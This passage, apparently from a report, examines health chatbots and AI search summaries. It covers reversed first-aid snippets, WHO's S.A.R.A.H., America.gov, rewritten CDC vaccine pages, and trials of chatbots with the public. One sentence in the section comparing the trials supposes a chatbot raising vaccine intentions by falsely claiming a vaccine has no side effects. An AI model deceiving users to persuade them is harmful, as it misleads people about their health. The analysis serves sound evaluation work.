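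### A search snippet that reversed first-aid advice

Search engines also copy answers from web pages, and no editor checks that the copied words make sense on their own. In October 2021, people shared screenshots of a Google search about what to do after a seizure. A featured snippet, a passage that Google's software extracts from a page, appeared above the usual links. It listed holding the person down and putting something in the person's mouth, both of which the original page, from University of Utah Health, had listed as things not to do.

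This probably happened because a heading such as "Do not" and the bullet points below it are separate elements on a web page. Each bullet point is about seizures and is phrased as an instruction, so software looking for a list of steps will rate them highly. If it copies the bullet points without the heading, it removes the two words that apply to all of them. Extractive readers are prone to dropping negations, and here the omission reversed the meaning of a whole list.

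Suppose a health agency publishes a list headed "These do not cure COVID-19" that includes ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine. If software extracted the list without its heading, the items would look like treatments, and the link below them would lead to a real agency page. Publishers can guard against this by repeating the negation in every item ("Ivermectin does not cure COVID-19"), so that no item is dangerous if copied alone.

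### Generated answers from WHO and Google

By 2024, health bodies had begun to offer AI-generated answers. That April, WHO launched S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health), an animated figure that talked with users in eight languages about subjects such as diet, tobacco and mental health. Bloomberg reported the same month that S.A.R.A.H. ran on GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. When asked about the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, S.A.R.A.H. replied that the drug was still in clinical trials, although the FDA had approved it in January 2023. WHO had warned users that the answers might not always be accurate.

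The outdated answer about lecanemab is a typical error of a model that answers from memory, and it occurred in a service that carried WHO's name. A bot with stored answers would probably have had no entry on the drug. At worst it would have returned an answer about something else, which users can usually notice more easily than an outdated fact about the right drug.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, reach many more people. They draw on web pages the search finds, so they are a form of retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2026 The Guardian reported several errors in their health advice. One was advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of the right advice, because patients who lose too much weight may not be able to tolerate treatment. Other summaries listed normal ranges for liver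 tests without allowing for age or sex. Google later removed the summaries for some searches about liver tests.

Journalists and the charities that helped them chose these examples because they were bad, so we can't use them to estimate how often the summaries are wrong. None of the examples was about COVID-19. But they show that dangerous errors reached the public from a service that had web pages to work from. Dietary advice for cancer patients depends on the type of cancer, so a summary can be wrong because it applies a page's general advice to the wrong patients.

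Good results for chatbots may not carry over to the AI summaries above search results. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the search summaries did worse. The test covered propaganda rather than health, so it is only a reason to test the two kinds of product separately. Readers are also less likely to notice errors in a summary if they don't open the links, and KFF's *Correcting False Health Claims and Navigating AI-Generated Information* (2026) cites research suggesting that people may visit the sources of AI-generated answers less often.

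### America.gov

The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, with the promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". President Trump presented it as a single entrance to all federal services, but Legum (2026) points out in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that at launch it only answered questions and was not connected to the agencies' systems. The government plans to let people complete forms and applications through it from early 2027.

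America.gov runs on two models, Gemini from Google and Grok from Elon Musk's company. The government has not published the instructions it gives them. The promise about sources limits which pages the service may draw on but, as with other retrieval-augmented generation, doesn't guarantee that those pages support every sentence in an answer.

Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Gounder is an infectious disease specialist and a medical correspondent for CBS News, which published the article the day after the chatbot's launch. She found that it got some things right and others wrong. She also points out that its health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who said on launch day that AI could give patients "a second opinion that is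 much better informed than any doctor".

Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), an opinion piece from an advocacy group, cites a harsher view from Paul Offit, a professor of pediatrics in Philadelphia, who considers the chatbot's information on vaccines false and biased. Offit and Gounder are both qualified to judge such answers, but questions chosen by an expert can't provide an error rate for the questions the public asks. Gounder also tested the service in its first hours, and the White House has said it will keep updating the service.

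How to fix a wrong answer depends on its cause. If the answer departs from an accurate cited page, the developers need to fix the software. If it repeats an error on the page, the software has worked as promised, and only the agency can fix the problem. A tester can tell which happened by opening the cited page, but not from a simple count of right and wrong answers.

### Answers that changed overnight

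The service attracted more attention for its answers about politics. When a user asked on launch day whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome", which contradicts President Trump. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it answered the same question a day later with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden had been the worst ever, citing official price data.

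The change was not clear-cut. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got a refusal at about 9:15 on the second morning, but a colleague in Arkansas got an answer. By the time Axios published the article that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again. The government may have changed the instructions, but there are other explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that if a question is close to what the model treats as too political, chance could determine whether the model answers it. The two models might also handle the question differently, or users might receive stored copies of earlier replies, which America.gov keeps for up to two hours.

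None of the reported refusals concerned health, but vaccines are a political subject in the United States, and a rule against political commentary could affect questions about them. A refusal on America.gov might mean that the sources don't contain the answer, or that somebody has ruled the subject out. A user who asks whether a vaccine is safe and gets no answer can't tell which, and might conclude that the government is hiding something.

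The episode also suggests that a government chatbot will not always repeat the government's current position. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analyzed the first day's answers and found them generally based on evidence, even when official records contradicted the administration. Federal records come from many agencies and years, and most predate any particular president. A chatbot that relies on them can therefore contradict the officials who launched it, at least until those officials change the records or the instructions.

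### When the official page is wrong

Officials had already changed some of the records on vaccines. The CDC used to state on its website that studies had found "no link" between vaccines and autism. The agency rewrote the page in November 2025, as National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025) and Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported. Both outlets are strongly critical of Kennedy, but the new wording was public. In it, the agency called the claim that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out a link. Large studies in several countries have looked for a link and found none. No study can rule out every possible effect, so the new wording sets a standard of proof that no vaccine or medicine could meet.

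Now suppose that somebody asks a chatbot restricted to this page whether vaccines cause autism. The table compares two invented answers.

| Answer | Does the rewritten page support it? | Does it fit the research? |
|---|---|---|
| "Scientists have not ruled out that vaccines cause autism." | Yes | No, it suggests a doubt that the studies don't justify |
| "Vaccines do not cause autism." | No, the page disputes it | Yes |

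A source check like the one SourceCheckup automates would pass the first answer and fail the second. Before the rewrite, it would have given the opposite results, even though the software had not changed. A model that followed its source more faithfully would repeat the source's error more reliably, as it would with a retracted study.

CDC also kept the page's old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk pointing to a note, where it explained that the heading had stayed because of an agreement with a senator. An extractive reader that returned the heading would have given a true answer, but only because it ignored the text below.

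Similar problems affect official material on COVID-19. KFF's *Rare or Unverified Outcomes Shape Vaccine Safety and Gender Care Debates* (2026) discusses a federal memo about deaths that officials attributed to COVID-19 vaccines, and warns that such actions can lend credibility to claims that go beyond the evidence. A chatbot that cited the memo could report its contents correctly and still give the user a false idea of the risk.

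In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) produced a "Covid Recommendation FAQ" to explain Kennedy's change to the vaccine recommendations. Medical experts told KFF Health News that it distorted some legitimate studies and cited others that were disputed and unpublished, according to Pain News Network's *RFK Jr. Wants Everyone To Use Health Wearables. Should Patients Be Worried?* An HHS spokesperson denied any distortion and said that the data raised legitimate safety concerns. HHS had not put the document on its website when KFF Health News reported on it, so a chatbot that searched public pages would not have found it. But if a health department had loaded it into an FAQ bot, the bot would have repeated the disputed claims even if it matched every question to the right entry.

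In such cases an older model without any documents might do better. If its training text dates mostly from before the changes, it will probably answer that vaccines don't cause autism. This would be luck, since the same model would also miss real corrections. Using several independent sources is a more dependable safeguard. Colorado's team checked its answers against federal, state and international bodies and a newspaper, so a sudden change at one of them would have stood out, and people would have decided what to do about it. America.gov is designed to use only official government sources, which removes much of this protection.

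### Why official sources still matter

For some questions, the official source can't be wrong in the usual sense. If a parent asks which vaccines the federal government recommends for a six-year-old, the government's current schedule is the answer, even if most pediatricians disagree with it. Whether the schedule is wise is a separate question that depends on the evidence. This distinction became more important in August 2026, when President Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccine policy. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Trump publicly blamed the vaccines for a rise in autism, while Kennedy's research had yet to produce evidence of a link. A good chatbot would present the new recommendations as the government's position, not as a scientific finding.

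People can also hold the publisher of an official page to account. When CDC changed its page on autism, reporters could compare the old and new wording and name the agency responsible, and within days doctors and politicians demanded an explanation. Nobody can inspect a closed-book model's parameters in that way, and the instructions behind America.gov are hidden too. A private website that publishes the same false claim may have no named author and no duty to answer complaints.

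Errors are also easier to correct than in a closed-book model, which needs retraining. If an agency restores an accurate page, every service that retrieves it can soon give the accurate answer, although stored replies on America.gov might delay this by up to two hours. But a bad edit spreads just as quickly, and an agency whose leaders made the edit on purpose may not reverse it for years. For anyone choosing sources for a chatbot, the right to demand a correction is therefore most useful where courts, legislators or voters can force the agency to make one.

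## Trials with members of the public

A chatbot can answer accurately and still not help, because people may leave an important detail out of the question, misread the answer or not believe it. Testing the software alone won't reveal these problems. Several trials have tested chatbots with members of the public, mostly as a way to help them make medical decisions or to persuade them to accept a vaccine.

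### Accurate models, less accurate users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

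| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | Not significantly different from the people using models |

In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds of the time, partly because people omitted symptoms that were in the written scenario. Participants then left many of the relevant conditions out of their final answers. The models often suggested several possibilities, and people had no good way to tell which was right. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the same sudden, severe headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain, in similar terms, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

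The three models date from 2024. Newer ones may reduce the first loss by asking for missing details, as OpenAI's comparison with physicians suggests. The second loss occurs when people read the answer, so a more knowledgeable model won't necessarily prevent it. The first loss should be smaller for a question such as "What is the incubation period?", which needs no personal details, than for "Can I visit my grandmother on Saturday?", which depends on symptoms, test results and dates that the user may not think to mention.

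### Scripted chatbots and vaccine intentions

The COVID-19 trials mostly tested scripted bots with stored answers and measured whether users became more willing to be vaccinated. The Communication Initiative summarizes a French experiment by Altay and colleagues in which participants chose from 51 questions about the vaccines. The answers linked to scientific articles, agency reports, news stories and Wikipedia. The number of participants with positive attitudes toward the vaccines rose from 145 of 338 (43%) before the conversation to 199 (59%) a few minutes later.

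*Conversations with a concern-addressing chatbot increase COVID-19 vaccination intentions*, by Rosenzweig and Offer-Westort, reports a larger trial in Kenya and Nigeria. The trial tested a scripted bot on Facebook Messenger with people who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. The bot had more than 22,000 users and worked only in English, according to allAfrica's *AI Chatbots Can Boost Public Health in Africa*. One of the two researchers describes the design in Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?*. The pair first tried several replies to each concern and kept those that worked best, then compared the improved bot with one that delivered fixed messages in the style of a public service announcement.

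Splitting the trial into two stages avoids the common mistake of picking the most successful replies and measuring their effect on the same people, which inflates the result because some replies did well by luck. The comparison was fairly demanding, because both groups received pro-vaccine messages from a bot. The bot that responded to people's own concerns raised willingness and intentions more than the fixed messages did, especially among those who had been most hesitant. The effect may have been larger in this group partly because people who were already willing had less room to move up the scale.

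The trial did not check whether people went on to get vaccinated. Still, it was one of only two studies to report a benefit among the 54 that Hu, Oppong and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Natural Language Processing Technologies for Public Health in Africa*. Eight of the 54 tried to measure an effect on health. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *Evaluating the effectiveness of multilingual COVID-19 vaccine chatbots*, on trials in Asia, reports mixed findings that depended on the target population.

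Researchers in Argentina did measure vaccinations, in a trial of a WhatsApp bot with 249,705 people in Chaco, a poor province where only a third of eligible people had had a booster. The Communication Initiative reports that vaccination was 1.6 percentage points higher with the bot than in the control group. Because the bot mainly made it easier to get the vaccine, this result is evidence for removing practical obstacles, but it provides little evidence about whether people believed or understood any answers.

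### A generated conversation against a government page

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, tested generated answers in a trial with a more demanding comparison. The team, based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK to one of four groups. Each parent had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine and, as far as the parent knew, had not had it. One group received no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading government material about the vaccine. The other two talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination. It used its default style with one of these groups and wrote short, conversational replies to the other.

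The preprint *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025) reports results for 930 parents on a 100-point scale of how likely they were to vaccinate their child. Their average score at the start was 28.2.

| Group | Gain over no message, immediately | Gain over no message, after 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | About 12 points | 7.4 points |
| GPT-4o, default style | 10.3 points | Not significant |
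| GPT-4o, conversational style | 7.1 points | Not significant |

The default chatbot and the government material did about equally well at first, but only the material had a lasting effect. The conversational version was significantly worse than the material immediately and after 45 days. No group reported more vaccinations than the group that received no message.

Inaccurate replies probably do not explain the chatbots' weaker results. A clinician reviewed 50 of the replies and found all of them accurate and appropriate. However, with no errors in 50, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the researchers sampled only from replies that another model had rated high on evidence-based information. The chatbots also gave people about as much to read as the government texts did, averaging 623 words per conversation compared with 589 to 680 words for the texts.

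The trial may overstate what a government page achieves in practice, because participants could not move on for three minutes and many people would otherwise close the page sooner. In TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?*, Sehgal concedes that some hesitant parents might not spend three minutes on the page, and adds that chatbots are more interactive.

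Other trials of HPV chatbots had better results but compared the chatbots with weaker alternatives. Sehgal and colleagues cite one by Xu and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by about four points more than a CDC brochure did. Parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure, but they talked to the chatbot for an average of twelve minutes. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave parents in China access to a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks. They were almost four times as likely as parents who received no intervention to get their daughters vaccinated or schedule the vaccination. That is a more meaningful outcome than intention, but the trial can't show whether a good leaflet would have worked as well.

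Comparing the Kenyan and Nigerian trial with the Pennsylvania one cannot show whether stored answers persuade better than generated ones, because the trials differed in the vaccine, the country, the fixed message and the time people spent on it. Both trials also measured persuasion, which does not show whether answers were accurate. A chatbot could raise intentions to get vaccinated by falsely claiming that a vaccine has no side effects.

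### Why people trusted Vira

Trust can also come from the organization behind a chatbot. Johns Hopkins University and IBM built Vira, a chatbot for questions about COVID-19 vaccines. It matched each message to at most one of 100 common concerns and returned one of up to four prepared replies. Weeks, Sangha and colleagues collected 58 questionnaires from young adults and health workers in US cities and interviewed 11 people in 2021 for *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot*.

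Nearly all the interviewees considered Vira trustworthy because it came from Johns Hopkins rather than the government or a drug company. Half thought the website should have made the connection clearer, since the university's logo appeared only at the bottom of the home page. One health worker did not trust the bot because she didn't know who was sponsoring it. Vira's mascot, a smiling cartoon face, hurt the bot's credibility. Half of the young interviewees found the face too childish, and the team later replaced it with a plainer design in blue and purple.

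People also valued privacy. Some felt freer to ask Vira a question that might sound foolish or put them at odds with their doctor. One health worker sent people home with the link so they could ask what they had been embarrassed to ask her.

These reasons for trust don't help a user judge a particular reply. Only half of the questionnaire respondents agreed that Vira understood them well, and the Johns Hopkins name would appear even on a reply that the software had matched to the wrong concern. A respected name is useful evidence if the organization checks its stored answers, as Johns Hopkins did, but it offers less assurance when a model writes a new answer to each question.

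The sample was also unusually favorable to the bot. Of the 58 respondents, 55 had been vaccinated, and the researchers excluded anyone determined to refuse vaccination. They recruited through advertisements bearing the Johns Hopkins name, which probably attracted people who already trusted the university.

### Can readers spot a false answer?

The available experiments suggest that lay readers are poor at judging the accuracy of AI medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated medical answers written by doctors and by an AI system without being able to tell which were which. The researchers had sorted the AI answers by accuracy, and participants rated even the low-accuracy ones about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers received slightly higher average ratings than the doctors' answers, but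 the difference was not significant.

The high-accuracy AI answers did significantly better than the doctors' answers on most measures, so the ratings may have partly reflected accuracy. But a reader who finds an inaccurate answer as convincing as a doctor's has no reason to check it elsewhere.

People's trust in health information also depends on who they are told wrote it. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied both the actual author of a text and the author named on its label. Participants trusted text from a language model slightly more than text from human professionals, but they trusted text labelled as AI-written less (an average of 3.82 out of 5) than text labelled as written by professionals (4.04). The label had a larger effect than the actual author. Labelling answers as AI-written could make people more careful, but it lowers trust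 in accurate AI answers as well as false ones.

Citations should be more useful because they let readers check the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Citations raised trust even when they were random, so people were partly responding to the presence of a source.

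Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. They may have found that the sources were irrelevant, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations. The two explanations are hard to separate because participants chose whether to check. Under either one, citations can make an unsupported answer more convincing to people who don't open them.

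A verbatim quotation next to the answer might work better, since readers could compare the two without leaving the page. They could then spot a wrong number or a missing "not", provided the quotation included any qualifying words. No published experiment appears to have tested whether quotations help lay readers catch false COVID-19 answers.

Such an experiment would have to measure how people respond to both true and false answers. Suppose readers accept 90% of true answers and 70% of false ones. If adding a citation raises these figures to 95% and 85%, readers trust the answers more, but the gap between true and false shrinks from 20 points to 10. If adding a quotation instead leaves acceptance of true answers at 90% and lowers acceptance of false ones to 40%, the gap grows to 50 points. An average trust score would make the citation look like the better feature, even though the quotation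 helps readers tell true answers from false ones.

### The missing comparison

No trial appears to have compared copied and generated COVID-19 answers with the same users and questions. One reason is that when health bodies and researchers were testing COVID-19 chatbots, almost none of the bots could compose a reply. By the time generators were good enough, interest had moved to other vaccines and general medical advice.

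A trial could separate the effects of copying and of having a text with four randomly assigned groups:

| Group | What participants receive |
|---|---|
| Page only | The health agency's page, with no chatbot |
| Copied answer | An exact quotation that a model selects from the page |
| Composed answer with the page | The same model's own wording, based on the page |
| Composed answer from memory | The same model's answer without the page |

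Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of copying, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of having a text. The page-only group matters because in the Pennsylvania trial a government page did at least as well as a chatbot. The controls could follow Brand and Stafford's *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (2022), which repeated the French experiment with vaccine-hesitant people in the UK. It controlled the amount and trustworthiness of the information to try to isolate what made the chatbot effective. A new trial would also need answers of similar length, since the annotators who compared SciBERT's answers preferred longer ones.

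Some questions should be difficult in ways that affect the designs differently. For one question, the page could be out of date. For another, the page could lack the answer, so the right response is to abstain. The answer to a third could depend on a condition stated in an earlier paragraph, which a short quotation would leave out. The researchers would set the correct answers in advance, specifying the date and virus variant where these matter.

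The main outcome should be what participants believe and would do after reading, because that is where Bean and colleagues found the largest loss. For example, participants could say how long they would watch for symptoms after an exposure, then answer again 45 days later. If 80% of people made the right decision with one design and 85% with another, the trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming one question per person. The four groups would total about 3,600 people, far fewer than took part in Kenya and Nigeria. Some participants would read false answers about their health, so the researchers would have to correct these at the end of each session and measure later beliefs only on questions where the answer had been right.
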